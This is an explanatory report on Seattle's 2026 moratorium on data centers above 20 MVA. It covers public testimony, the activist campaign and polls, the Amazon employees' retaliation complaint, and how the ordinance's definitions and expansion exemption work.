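# Seattle's 2026 data center moratorium and the residents who asked the council to keep it

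## What did Seattle residents ask the council to do in July 2026?

At a public hearing on Wednesday 15 July 2026, nearly every speaker asked the Seattle city council to keep its moratorium on large data centers, and at least one wanted a complete ban. The council had adopted the moratorium, a 365-day legal freeze on applications to build large data centers, in June, and the hearing took place five weeks into the freeze. Data centers house computers and network equipment for storing and processing data, and have their own cooling and backup power. Companies want many more of them because training and running AI models takes far more computing, and therefore more electricity, than most earlier software did.

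The freeze covers new facilities with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center is close to 20 megawatts (MW), or 20 million watts. KIRO 7 (2026), a local television station, reported that 20 MVA is enough to power 16,000 homes. Seattle as a whole uses about 1,100 MW on average, and the five projects that set off the dispute could together have drawn 369 MW at their peak, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). Their power would have come from Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, which also serves some neighboring cities. Sundberg (2026) pointed out in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* that owning the utility gives Seattle's politicians another way to influence data centers besides zoning.

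The hearing was due to start at 9:30 a.m. on the second floor of City Hall, and no vote was taken at it. KIRO 7 announced it as a city council hearing, but it may have been a session of the council's Land Use and Sustainability Committee. That committee had handled the moratorium bill and had met at the same hour on a Wednesday in May to discuss it, according to tldrgov's *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), an online meeting summary.

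Nearly all the detail about the testimony comes from one news story, MyNorthwest's *‘Ban data centers entirely’*. It quotes several speakers without naming them and doesn't give the number of people who spoke. "Nearly every speaker" leaves open the possibility that someone wanted the restrictions lifted, but the story quotes no such person. The city posts video of the committee's meetings on Seattle Channel's *2026/2027 Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), where readers can check for names and dissenters.

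### What the speakers wanted

The most common request was to keep the freeze, which required no action from the council because the freeze lasts until June 2027 unless the council ends it early. One speaker who wanted to keep it argued that land, water and energy are finite and that the city should allocate them according to public priorities.

Another speaker wanted data centers to pay for new renewable power and the grid improvements that go with it, "or we should ban them." A very large new customer can force a utility to buy or build more generation and to strengthen its lines and substations, and unless the utility charges that customer for the work, everyone else shares the cost. The speaker's condition goes further than protecting other customers' bills, which only requires data centers to cover their costs, whatever kind of power they use. Requiring new renewable power also stops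 them from taking clean electricity that others already rely on. The council had asked for bills to be protected in the work plan attached to the moratorium, which lists studies and draft laws with deadlines, but its instruction to City Light there does not mention new renewable generation.

Another request was for community conversations to determine how much data center capacity anyone builds. "Residents deserve a voice in deciding what AI infrastructure is actually needed," one speaker told the council. The work plan has no step for residents to help decide total capacity. It does call for city departments to consult neighborhood groups, unions, tribes, environmental organizations and the industry on the terms for allowing a data center, through a community benefits framework that lists what a developer should give or guarantee to the people nearby.

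One speaker, worried about new data centers in South Seattle and Tukwila, saw a complete ban as the only way to protect those communities and meet the state's climate goals. The speaker warned that the data centers would create "heat islands" (places hotter than their surroundings) and add air, water, noise and light pollution, putting neighbors' health at risk. A complete ban would go well beyond the moratorium, which doesn't cover smaller data centers. If only Seattle adopted the ban, it wouldn't apply in Tukwila, which is a separate city with its own zoning.

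Another speaker was more cautious, suggesting that during the work plan the city should stay open to the possibility that large data centers do not fit its climate goals and that their benefits do not outweigh the resources they use. In this view, the studies might end up supporting a ban. The speaker who wanted developers to pay for renewable power would accept data centers that met that condition. Only one of the people MyNorthwest quoted asked for an outright ban, despite what the headline suggests.

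Speakers and reporters talked about "AI data centers," but Seattle's law has no such category. The council defined a data center by its main use, equipment and size. The freeze would therefore cover a new 25 MVA building that stores hospital records on its servers but not a new 15 MVA building full of AI chips.

### Why the hearing took place when it did

The moratorium had about eleven months left at the time of the July hearing. The council had passed it 9–0 on 9 June and Mayor Katie Wilson had signed it on 11 June, as the legislative history in Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) shows. MyNorthwest reported that Seattle's leaders were considering an extension, and described the hearing as part of a review of whether to renew the freeze, adopt permanent regulations or prohibit new AI data centers. The council does face those choices, but it was not making them in July.

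A deadline in state law determined the timing of the hearing. Washington State Legislature's *Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023) allows a city to adopt a moratorium before holding a public hearing, but requires the hearing within 60 days of adoption. This lets the city act before developers can rush in applications, while still giving people a chance to object. Seattle took this route and declared an emergency so that the moratorium would start at once. The council voted on 9 June, so the deadline for the hearing was 8 August. Council members had mentioned the requirement when they first announced the proposal, in Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*.

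The same statute requires a city to adopt findings of fact, the written reasons that justify its moratorium, either before the hearing or immediately after it. Seattle's council had already put its findings into the ordinance, so it did not need to vote. City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) gave the hearing two purposes, to take testimony and to consider adding further findings.

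Some speakers talked about the moratorium's future, as KIRO 7 had told its audience they could. But that testimony won't count toward a renewal. The council can renew the moratorium for six months at a time, and state law requires it to hold another hearing and make findings before each renewal.

### Who comes to a hearing

A session at 9:30 on a Wednesday morning draws people who care a lot and are able to attend, in person or online. The committee's earlier session on the moratorium, on 20 May, gives some idea of who they are. According to the machine-made transcript in City Council Transcripts' *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), 18 people had signed up to speak in person and 21 remotely, on several bills, and the chair limited each of them to one minute. Supporters of the moratorium included staff and organizers from the climate group 350 Seattle, an organizer from the national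 environmental group Food & Water Watch and a representative of a hospitality workers' union. A board member of a neighborhood business association, who had spent more than thirteen years at Google and Amazon, argued that data centers create no jobs. One woman who worked for a tech company told the committee that this was not how she wanted to spend her limited days off.

Some speakers wanted more than the council was offering. Two of them objected to a sentence in the draft that credited data centers with contributing to economic growth, but the council kept the sentence.

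Before the May session, organizers used a sign-up page, Action Network's *No New Data Centers in Seattle at City Council* (2026), to gather people who would come and make their opposition heard. It is less clear whether they did the same for July, but the July speaker who wanted a complete ban listed the same harms, in the same order, as a Central District resident had described to the committee in May: heat islands and an increase in air, water, noise and light pollution. Either the same person came back or two people drew on the same text, and both explanations point to a campaign already under way rather than a fresh sample of residents.

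Organizing doesn't discredit the testimony. People organize because they care, and a hearing is a good way for officials to learn which arguments opponents find most pressing and how much trouble they will take to make them. But it can't show what percentage of residents agree. Neither can the more than 100,000 messages of opposition that campaigners counted before the council's vote, reported in 350 Seattle's *Data center resistance*, because that figure counts messages rather than residents.

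Polls are better suited to that question, but the ones that bear on it sampled the whole country. They agree that data centers are unpopular and disagree about how unpopular:

- In March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area, and that nearly half of all Americans were strongly opposed, by the account in GeekWire's *Data center resistance comes home to Seattle*.
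- In June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only 14% would support a data center in their community for the AI projects of companies such as Meta and Amazon. In the same poll 77% were concerned that AI data centers would raise their electricity costs, as reported in CoStar News' *Data center opponents say protests signal growing political significance* (2026).
- In a survey of nearly 7,000 people by Milltown Partners, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026).

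The wording probably accounts for some of the large gap between 14% and 38%, because a question that mentions AI and names the biggest technology companies prompts people to judge those companies too. Milltown Partners' figures also call for some caution because it advises AI labs and startups, although the survey results did not flatter its clients. In the same survey, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one.

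If Seattle resembled the country, supporters of a freeze would outnumber opponents by about three to one, and roughly a third of residents would be on neither side. The July speakers favored a freeze by a much wider margin, and people with no firm view seldom testify. Critics made their case elsewhere. In August, the Seattle Times opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) accused the city of choosing to "treat our digital plumbing as Public Enemy Number One."

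### The Olympia rally and the national protest

Opponents planned to rally in Olympia, the state capital, on Saturday 18 July, three days after the hearing. MyNorthwest described the rally as part of a nationwide protest against new data centers and the tax incentives for them.

It made sense to take that complaint to Olympia, because the state legislature, not Seattle, controls the incentives. Washington exempts data centers in King County, which includes Seattle, and two neighboring counties from sales tax on servers and power equipment. Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026) estimated for the legislature, in *2026 tax preference review*, that the exemption saved its users $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026. Lawmakers had just ended another data center tax break, effective 1 July, but kept the benefits for new facilities, GeekWire reported. They had also let a bill die that would have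 made data centers disclose more about their energy and water use and cover the cost of their extra demand. That bill, described in Columbia Basin Herald's *Data center regulation stalls amid tech industry pushback* (2026), was close to what one of the Seattle speakers requested a few months later.

It is unclear how many people came to Olympia. MyNorthwest's story appeared before the rally, and the organizers of the national protest had no counts for individual cities when reporters asked. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) gives the number of protests nationwide, and CoStar News put total attendance in the thousands. That could still mean small crowds, since two thousand people across 142 protests would average about 14 at each. Local organizers told Reuters that about a dozen people came in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in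 California's Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Turnout fell short of expectations in some places, though a spokesman for the organizers said he was thrilled with it. The protest was more impressive for its reach than its size, with 18 events in Texas, a Republican stronghold, more than in any other state.

The coordinator was HumansFirst, a group co-founded by Amy Kremer, who had earlier helped lead the Tea Party. That right-wing populist movement began in 2009 to protest taxes and government overreach. The organizers demanded openness in how developers and officials plan data centers, protection of resources and environmental health, community benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, replied that its members were already working with residents and lawmakers and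 paying for new power generation and transmission.

Much of the HumansFirst list would have been popular at Seattle City Hall, but the group's leaders disagreed with the Seattle speakers about the main request, a moratorium. Kremer and some of the other organizers told Reuters that they did not support moratoriums like the one New York had just adopted, the first by any state. If anyone defended Seattle's moratorium and then rallied in Olympia, they joined a protest whose best-known leader opposed that kind of measure.

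Washington activists continued to demand a moratorium on new data center construction, calling a statewide day of action for Sunday 4 October. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) listed four events in Seattle: on the University of Washington campus, in the Beacon Hill neighborhood, at the John Lewis Memorial Bridge and along Fauntleroy Way Southwest.

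## Where did the proposals and the opposition come from?

The dispute began on 10 April 2026, when the Seattle Times reported that City Light had heard from four companies interested in building five large data centers. Kim wrote in *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle* that they could draw up to 369 MW, equal to roughly a third of the city's average use. That compares the data centers' peak with the city's average, and customers rarely draw their maximum. Still, the five would have been the first of their size in Seattle, and at full capacity they could have used nearly ten times as much power as the 30 or so data centers already there.

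Seattle City Council equated 369 MW with the demand of about 300,000 homes. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of roughly 2,000 homes per 10 MVA, which would put the figure at about 74,000. The utility may have counted each home's peak demand instead of its average, so megawatts are a safer measure than homes.

Developers usually build where land and electricity are cheap, often far from big cities, but many of those places have run out of spare power. Seattle owns dams on the Skagit and Pend Oreille rivers that often generate more power than the city needs. They haven't in recent dry years, and City Light has used up savings buying power on the wholesale market. It also expects to need nearly twice its maximum generation by 2033 as buildings and vehicles switch to electricity. Andy Strong, a City Light executive, told Kim that the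 proposals would also take up the time of engineers and project managers.

None of the five was close to construction. The developers were in what Strong called a "cluster study," in which the utility works out how it might supply a group of projects and very roughly what that would cost. City Light had recently sent them cost estimates, but no company had formally applied for service as of 19 April, according to GeekWire. Market analysts told Kim that data center operators propose many more projects than they build, probably to shop around for the best terms.

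### Who knew, and how many projects were left

City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements covering the companies' plans, and at first it would not identify the companies or the sites. The names came out within about a week. MyNorthwest's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates* reports that Strong named three of the companies to a local radio station: Prologis, a San Francisco real estate trust that invests in logistics facilities; Equinix, a California data center company; and Sabey, a data center developer based in Tukwila.

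The projects' exact locations were still secret in late May, when Ben Jones, the communications director of 350 Seattle, complained to the council that residents had learned of the projects only from a newspaper. Mayor Wilson had also learned of them that way, by Wilson's own account in The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium*. Council member Debora Juarez, whose committee oversees City Light, had already spent several months on a data center resolution by the end of April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium*, though that doesn't show that Juarez knew about these five proposals.

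Reports from the spring give different numbers of projects, mainly because two companies dropped out within three weeks. City Light never identified the first, though Microsoft and Amazon both denied being the company. The second was Sabey, which had asked for 68 MW at its existing Tukwila campus and announced its withdrawal on 30 April, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*.

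| Date in 2026 | Companies still interested | Data centers | Combined maximum demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Four, unnamed | Five | 369 MW |
| Mid-April | Equinix, Prologis, Sabey | Four | About 317 MW (by subtraction) |
| 30 April | Equinix, Prologis | Three | 249 MW |

The unnamed company's share is therefore about 52 MW. The remaining 249 MW was closer to a quarter of Seattle's average use than to a third, but the 369 MW figure kept appearing in news stories and the council's own releases until the June vote. Sundberg said two of the surviving projects were in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and the other was in Tukwila.

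Sabey blamed its withdrawal on a combination of internal design constraints, and the unnamed company gave no public reason for its own. The public outcry may have influenced either company, but so may the cost of grid upgrades.

In late April, an engineering firm filed plans for a four-story, $220 million data center at 3625 First Avenue South on behalf of an unnamed client. It may have been one of the SoDo projects. Miller (2026), in *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area*, pointed out that filing early could be a way to avoid a moratorium. Digital Realty, which City Light had not named, filed for a site at 301 Virginia Street 11 days before the council voted.

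### How the campaign worked

The groups behind the opposition had been working on AI since the fall of 2025. 350 Seattle, an activist group called Troublemakers and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America held panels on the subject and helped communities elsewhere in Washington fight large data centers. They therefore already had an argument and people to send it to when the story broke.

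A TikTok video by Evan Sutton of Troublemakers drew more than 32,000 views in about a week. The three groups also asked their supporters to email the mayor and the council. Sutton counted more than 54,000 messages by 18 April, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals*. Jones counted 93,270 by the afternoon of 20 May, and council members put the total above 98,000 on 9 June. So more than half of the messages arrived in the first eight days, before the council had a bill to discuss.

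Council member Eddie Lin's office gave The Guardian a much smaller number, a little over 10,000 emails from local residents in favor of the moratorium. The counts may be consistent, if each supporter's message went to the mayor and all nine council members. If so, about ten thousand people took part, which is still a lot for a local zoning question.

On 19 May, 27 organizations sent the council a joint letter, which Food & Water Watch (2026) published. The signatories included the teachers' union, a hospitality workers' union, neighborhood groups, Resist Tech Monopolies and Strippers Are Workers. They wrote that City Light had raised its rates by more than 14% in four years and expected further increases of 7% to 11% a year through 2032, so the city shouldn't add to the strain to benefit very profitable companies. They also blamed AI for lost jobs and growing inequality, and asked for time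 to decide under what circumstances, "if any," new data centers would be good for Seattle.

Some of the organizers wanted more than a moratorium. Sutton told Sundberg that the ideal would be to shut down the "hyperscalers," the companies with the largest data centers, everywhere, but that a pause followed by strong standards would be a significant win. According to The Guardian, activists asked for a moratorium instead of a ban because more groups would support it and the result might be the same. Jones reasoned that if the AI investment boom collapsed during the year, nobody would build the projects anyway. This helps explain why some speakers treated the moratorium as a first step when they returned to City Hall in July.

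The Guardian reported that more than 50 people spoke for the moratorium on 20 May and nobody spoke against it. That number probably combines two committee meetings held the same day. Audrey Wang Gosselin, an electrical engineer who specializes in power and renewable energy, told council members that the grid was not ready for such large loads. Wang Gosselin is also on the board of 350 Seattle, which was part of the campaign for the moratorium, but City Light had expressed a milder version of the same worry. Another speaker, Rebecca Young, objected that new data centers would probably go to South Seattle and Tukwila, which already had more than their share of industry and pollution.

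Jones said that a "huge number" of tech workers had come forward because people in Seattle now associated AI with losing their jobs. Microsoft and Amazon had laid off thousands of local workers over the previous year while spending heavily on AI. But neither company runs a data center in Seattle, as GeekWire noted, so the moratorium would first affect developers such as Equinix and Prologis.

### From the mayor's statement to the vote

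Sutton told FOX 13 that Lin and another council member, Alexis Mercedes Rinck, were exploring a moratorium within about a week of the Seattle Times story. On 18 April, Wilson (2026) told residents in *Statement on data centers* that the city had not authorized or permitted any new data centers and that a moratorium was one of the options under study. On 30 April, Lin, Juarez and council president Joy Hollingsworth announced that they would introduce a moratorium and Juarez's resolution calling for impact studies.

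The mayor's office followed on 1 May with *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers*, which described a freeze on data centers of 10 MW or more, about half the threshold the council eventually chose. The office promised new City Light terms for data centers, rates that would protect other customers, lobbying for a state law in 2027, and a study that would include where data centers would go if Seattle permanently banned or restricted them. For background, it reproduced warnings about pollution and water from a policy toolkit by AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry. Most of those warnings were about the country as a whole, where data centers often run on gas or coal power, so they are a poor guide to a city with its own hydroelectric dams.

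The sponsors avoided sounding hostile to the technology. "I don't see us having a permanent ban on all data centers," Lin said in early May, in Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* (2026), and Hollingsworth said the proposal was "not a knee-jerk reaction." Juarez suggested at the first council discussion that the city wouldn't want businesses to think it was uninterested in AI. On 20 May, Hollingsworth said the council was not trying to hinder growth.

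Both committees approved the measures unanimously on 3 June, and the full council did the same on 9 June. More than 50 people testified before the final vote. None spoke in favor of data centers, and many asked for a permanent ban. By then Juarez had changed her tone, and the audience cheered her wish to put a complete stop to both AI and new data centers. She was milder in the council's press release, where she pointed out that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers."

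Council member Bob Kettle came closest to defending the industry. He distinguished the huge new facilities from "traditional" data centers, including one downtown that he said heats half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's first responders. The council unanimously accepted his amendment, which added to the list of study topics how government, healthcare and education rely on existing data centers. Wilson told The Guardian it was unclear whether Seattle would ever want a large data center.

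### The Amazon employees' complaint

On 3 June, three Amazon software engineers, Darius Irani, Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand, testified for tighter regulation. They belonged to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group that has campaigned inside the company for years. Halverson reports in *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments* that they were not asking for an outright ban. Each began by saying they were proud to live in a city that legally protects employees from retaliation.

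Within about two weeks, an Amazon human resources staff member had called each of them to a separate video meeting about their testimony. Their lawyers described the meetings in a complaint to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights on 18 June. The staff member told all three that the investigation could lead to discipline, and told one that this could include dismissal (Claims Journal, *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls*, 2026). Irani called the meeting an interrogation and recalled hearing the same questions over and over.

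Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan replied that employees may talk about their working environment but need to follow certain procedures before speaking for the company. She said the three may have spoken "in their capacity as Amazonians and not as private citizens." She added that Amazon does not tolerate retaliation and had no plans to fire them, but might take action if it found a violation.

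The lawyers maintained that the three had testified on their own time and never mentioned their employer. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Schloesser's testimony. Fortune (2026) quoted Schloesser citing Amazon's $200 billion in planned capital spending and then criticizing "the leaders at my company" for laying off 30,000 corporate employees. Listeners could have guessed that the company was Amazon. But the quotation also does little to support Amazon's case, because an employee who publicly criticizes management is plainly not speaking on its behalf. If Amazon disciplines nobody, the complaint may depend on whether the investigation itself was retaliation. It is unclear whether the city office has reached a finding.

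The group's campaign continued after the episode. In November, more than 1,000 Amazon employees were pressing the company to slow its data center construction, according to *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning to Slow Its AI Data-Centre* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

### What the polls add

Seattle's campaign took place while opposition to data centers was rising across the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Another 25% neither supported nor opposed them. Expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same months. People who used AI heavily were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never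 used it (60% against 64%), so the tech workers who testified in Seattle were less unusual than they might seem.

Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area, which campaigners and reporters often quoted, comes from a survey conducted on 2–18 March, before the Seattle proposals became public. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, and the published answers include no neutral choice. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that opposition was lowest in the West, at 63%. Nationally, fewer people opposed a local nuclear plant (53%) than a local data center. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources the centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy.

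The poll closest to the council's vote was an Economist/YouGov survey conducted from 29 May to 1 June. It defined data centers as large facilities that house computer servers, without mentioning AI. YouGov (2026) found that 60% of the 1,604 adult citizens surveyed opposed building them in their community and 24% were in favor, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. An earlier poll in the series, from 9–11 May, found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but this is less relevant because it concerns the technology rather than the buildings.

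YouGov found that people under 30 were the age group least opposed to local data centers, at 50%, while Annenberg found they were the most opposed, at 70%. Age groups within a national sample are small, so neither result is reliable evidence about young people in Seattle.

Washington residents were friendlier to data centers before the dispute. In an online survey of 500 of them in November 2025, 46% supported a data center in their local area and 43% opposed one, a difference within the margin of error. More of them, 55%, supported development somewhere in the state. DHM Research's *DHM Panel Washington* (2025) introduced the questions by describing data centers as essential for AI, streaming and internet searches, which may have raised support, though it also mentioned their heavy use of electricity. DHM Research's *Opinions on AI, Data Centers, and Energy in Washington State* reports that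 King County was among the regions most supportive of development in the state. Its residents were also more likely than Washington residents as a whole to want data centers to pay more for electricity than other customers do. However, only about 145 of the respondents lived in the county, and the survey took place months before the five projects became public.

Support for a moratorium depends heavily on the alternative offered. In neighboring Oregon, 66% of voters, including 51% of Republicans, supported temporarily blocking the construction of AI data centers in a DHM poll reported by OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, reports a July poll of 2,202 registered voters nationwide in which 57% preferred "clear rules" and 23% preferred a moratorium. The rules option included transparency,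 community input and protection against higher bills, while the moratorium option would halt all new data centers with no end date. Seattle's council had combined the two, with a one-year freeze on the largest facilities while it wrote the rules.

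## What does the moratorium stop, and what does it let through?

The freeze runs for 365 days from 11 June 2026. During that time, developers can still apply to build data centers of up to 20 MVA, and owners of data centers that were already running can apply to add up to 20 MVA. Two large projects remain in the permit process because their developers filed just before the freeze began. Together they could draw nearly 100 MW at peak, about a quarter of the 369 MW that started the dispute.

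### What the law counts as a data center

Under the City of Seattle's ordinance, a facility is a data center only if it meets three conditions:

- Its primary use is to house, operate or co-locate computer and network equipment and to store, process and back up digital data.
- Its capacity is more than 20 MVA.
- It generally needs an uninterruptible power supply, along with cooling, backup power and batteries.

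The first condition exempts a hospital or factory that runs some servers. To stop developers from hiding a data center inside a larger project, the council also applied the freeze to "accessory" uses, which support the main use of a site, and to data centers that are only one component of a project. Adding ground-floor shops wouldn't exempt a project. The ordinance doesn't define "facility," so it is less clear how much of a mixed building has to be devoted to computing for the freeze to apply.

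"Capacity" has no definition either. It could mean the size of the connection to City Light's grid or the rating of the electrical equipment inside the building, and the two can differ.

The choice of unit also matters for projects close to the limit. Megavolt-amperes measure the total load that wires and transformers must carry, while megawatts measure the power that the machines actually consume. Engineers call the ratio between them the power factor:

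MW = MVA × power factor

At a power factor of 0.95, 20 MVA corresponds to 19 MW. A data center drawing 19.5 MW would need about 20.5 MVA, so the freeze would cover it even though its developer could truthfully advertise it as under 20 MW.

Planning staff can't apply a limit like this unless they know how much power a building will need, so the council told the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections to require that figure, in MVA, before it treats a land use application as complete.

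The definition will outlast the moratorium because the council wrote it into the land use code without an end date.

### What the freeze covers

The ordinance blocks the filing, acceptance, processing and approval of applications. A ban on approvals alone would have been weaker because developers could have kept filing during the year, and in Washington a complete application can lock in the rules in effect the day it is filed.

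The moratorium applies in every zone and covers new buildings, expansions and changes of use, such as turning a warehouse into a data center. Existing data centers can keep operating, and the ordinance doesn't stop City Light from studying how it would supply a project or negotiating with its developer.

Seattle's ordinances normally take effect 30 days after the mayor approves them. The emergency declaration removed that wait, but it required votes from three-quarters of the council, or seven of its nine members. The council also skipped the environmental review that a change in land use rules would normally need, saying it had to prevent "an imminent threat to public health and safety." The threat was that developers would file applications before the city had rules for data centers, though as far as City Light knew, nobody had yet applied to build on the sites it was studying.

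The emergency clause dealt with only part of that threat. Council members had announced the moratorium on 30 April, 42 days before it took effect, so anyone could file an application in the meantime. The council could have moved faster because it didn't have to hold a public hearing first, but the sponsors would have had less time to settle the definition, which was still in dispute in late May.

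### How the threshold rose from 10 MW to 20 MVA

The mayor's May statement gave a threshold of 10 MW. By 20 May, when the council's land use committee discussed the bill, the threshold had risen to 20 MVA. Council member Alexis Mercedes Rinck asked how the sponsors had chosen that figure.

According to the machine-made transcript on tldrgov, Lin answered that the sponsors had worked with council staff and "different stakeholders" and had largely adopted a 20 MW definition from a bill in that year's state legislature. Lin wanted Seattle to use the same definition as the state and other cities because separate definitions would make it hard to work together. The sponsors then changed the unit to MVA after some research. Lin said they had needed something quickly and expected the permanent rules to use different definitions.

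Eric McConaughey, a council staff member, said the threshold was also meant to cover data centers large enough to justify a year of study while leaving smaller ones alone. Before there was a bill, Lin had told FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?* that the concern was "mega data centers" and not the smaller ones already in the city.

Lin did not name the stakeholders, so it is unclear who, if anyone, asked for the higher number. Data center companies had an interest in it, but so did hospitals, universities and the city's technology staff.

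The state had no standard for Seattle to share, which weakened the argument for a shared definition. The bill Lin had in mind was probably House Bill 2515, which had already failed in March. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected the governor's working group to draft new legislation, but not until 2027. If lawmakers then choose a different threshold, Seattle will have to change its own to match.

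The change exempted projects between 10 and 20 MVA from the moratorium. Those projects still fall under City Light's separate terms for large data centers, which start at 10 MVA.

### How much existing data centers can grow

The exemption for expansions has two conditions. The facility must have been operating on 11 June 2026, and the application must add no more than 20 MVA. It doesn't matter whether the facility was already above the 20 MVA threshold. The results can look odd:

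| Facility | Application | Frozen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Build 19 MVA | No | Below the threshold |
| New | Build 25 MVA | Yes | Above the threshold |
| Operating on 11 June 2026 | Grow from 5 to 15 MVA | No | Stays below the threshold |
| Operating on 11 June 2026 | Grow from 18 to 38 MVA | No | Adds exactly 20 MVA |
| Operating on 11 June 2026 | Grow from 18 to 39 MVA | Yes | Adds 21 MVA |
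| Operating on 11 June 2026 | Grow from 30 to 50 MVA | No | Adds exactly 20 MVA |
| Opened after 11 June 2026 | Grow from 19 to 25 MVA | Yes | Too new for the exemption |

An owner with an 18 MVA data center can therefore apply for a total of 38 MVA, while a newcomer can't apply for 21.

The ordinance doesn't limit how many times an owner can use the exemption. The 20 MVA cap applies to "an application," and a data center that had grown from 18 to 38 MVA would still meet the requirement of having been in operation on 11 June 2026. Read literally, the ordinance would let its owner apply again and reach 58 MVA. The city could answer that "additional" means additional to the capacity on 11 June, which would make 20 MVA the total for the year. That reading fits the purpose of the freeze better, but the council could have made it explicit by adding a few words.

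Repeated expansions may never become a practical problem, because owners have only a year to design the work and find the power. But they don't need to finish building in that year, only to apply, because the freeze would otherwise block the application.

### Who the exemption helps

In its findings, the council recognized the data needs of existing businesses, public safety agencies, hospitals and schools, and expected those needs to grow. In a statement published by Seattle City Council after the vote, Lin pointed to smaller co-location facilities that process data for "911 call centers, municipal activities, hospitals, universities, and cancer research." Co-location data centers rent space and power to many customers, so a public agency's servers may be in the same building as a retailer's.

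The Guardian reported shortly before the final vote that activists wanted the exemption to name the kinds of data centers that could use it, such as those supporting emergency calls and healthcare. The council instead allowed any data center that was operating on 11 June to apply, whoever its customers are.

In *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers*, a story for the local news site The Burner, Krieg quotes Ben Jones of 350 Seattle as saying the exemption "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish." Krieg also relays a "doomsday scenario" from Adam Willems, another local journalist, in which existing data centers add 600 MW. That would be well over half of Seattle's average electricity use.

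The 600 MW probably comes from multiplying 20 MW by the 30 or so data centers that Sundberg counted in the Seattle area. It is a poor forecast because, judging by the Seattle Times' comparison with the five proposed projects, those data centers use only about 40 MW in total and would have to grow to about sixteen times their present size. Some of them are probably also outside the city, as Sabey's Tukwila campus is. But the total could legally exceed 600 MW if owners can use the exemption more than once.

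The critics have a stronger case when they say the exemption is broader than its purpose. A 2 MVA data center serving a hospital could grow to 20 MVA without an exemption, because the definition covers only facilities above that size. The exemption therefore helps only facilities that would exceed 20 MVA. Few hospitals or 911 centers are likely to need that much computing, but the large co-location buildings they rent from might. A rule based on customers would be hard to apply to those buildings because tenants change, but the council could have required owners to show that an essential service needed the extra capacity.

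### Small projects such as the one at Starbucks Center

A new data center below the threshold needs no exemption. In June, Colossus Data Center Advisors proposed one in Starbucks' headquarters building at 2401 Utah Avenue South in SoDo. It would take up 20,000 square feet of a former Amazon Fresh store and distribution center and have a capacity of less than 20 MW, according to Oladimeji's *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks' Seattle HQ in Washington* (2026).

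Seattle DJC's *'Small-scale' data center proposed at Starbucks HQ in SoDo* (2026) puts "small-scale" in quotation marks, and whether the description fits depends on the comparison. The project would be small beside the ones that alarmed residents in April, which averaged about 74 MW each. But if it came close to 20 MW, it could use about half as much power as all the area's existing data centers combined, and it would be close enough to the limit for the power factor to matter.

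The mayor's original 10 MW threshold might have covered it, depending on its exact capacity. A rule that applied to several projects together might have, too. The ordinance has no such rule, and it doesn't specify whether two adjacent 15 MVA buildings count as one facility or two.

### The two large projects that continue

Digital Realty, a Texas real estate investment trust with more than 300 data centers worldwide, wants to demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store at 301 Virginia Street in downtown Seattle and replace it with a six-story building. GeekWire reported that the data center would fill four floors, with a lab, offices and shops in the rest. The existing building now houses Cannonball Arts, an art and music venue on a short lease, according to Seattle DJC's *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (2026).

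The company's spokesperson called the project "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center." KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026) noted that the permit documents describe a co-location data center. Its use will therefore depend on its tenants. Digital Realty already runs a co-location data center in the Westin Building a few blocks away, which sends its waste heat across the street to warm Amazon's offices. The company's May filing proposed altering an older underground data center on the Virginia Street block, according to Seattle DJC's *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan* (2026).

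The other project is a nine-story data center in SoDo. The two buildings would add nearly 100 MW of demand at peak, according to an estimate that Krieg (2026) cited from the Seattle Times in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*. That is about 5% of the city's peak demand of about 2,000 MW.

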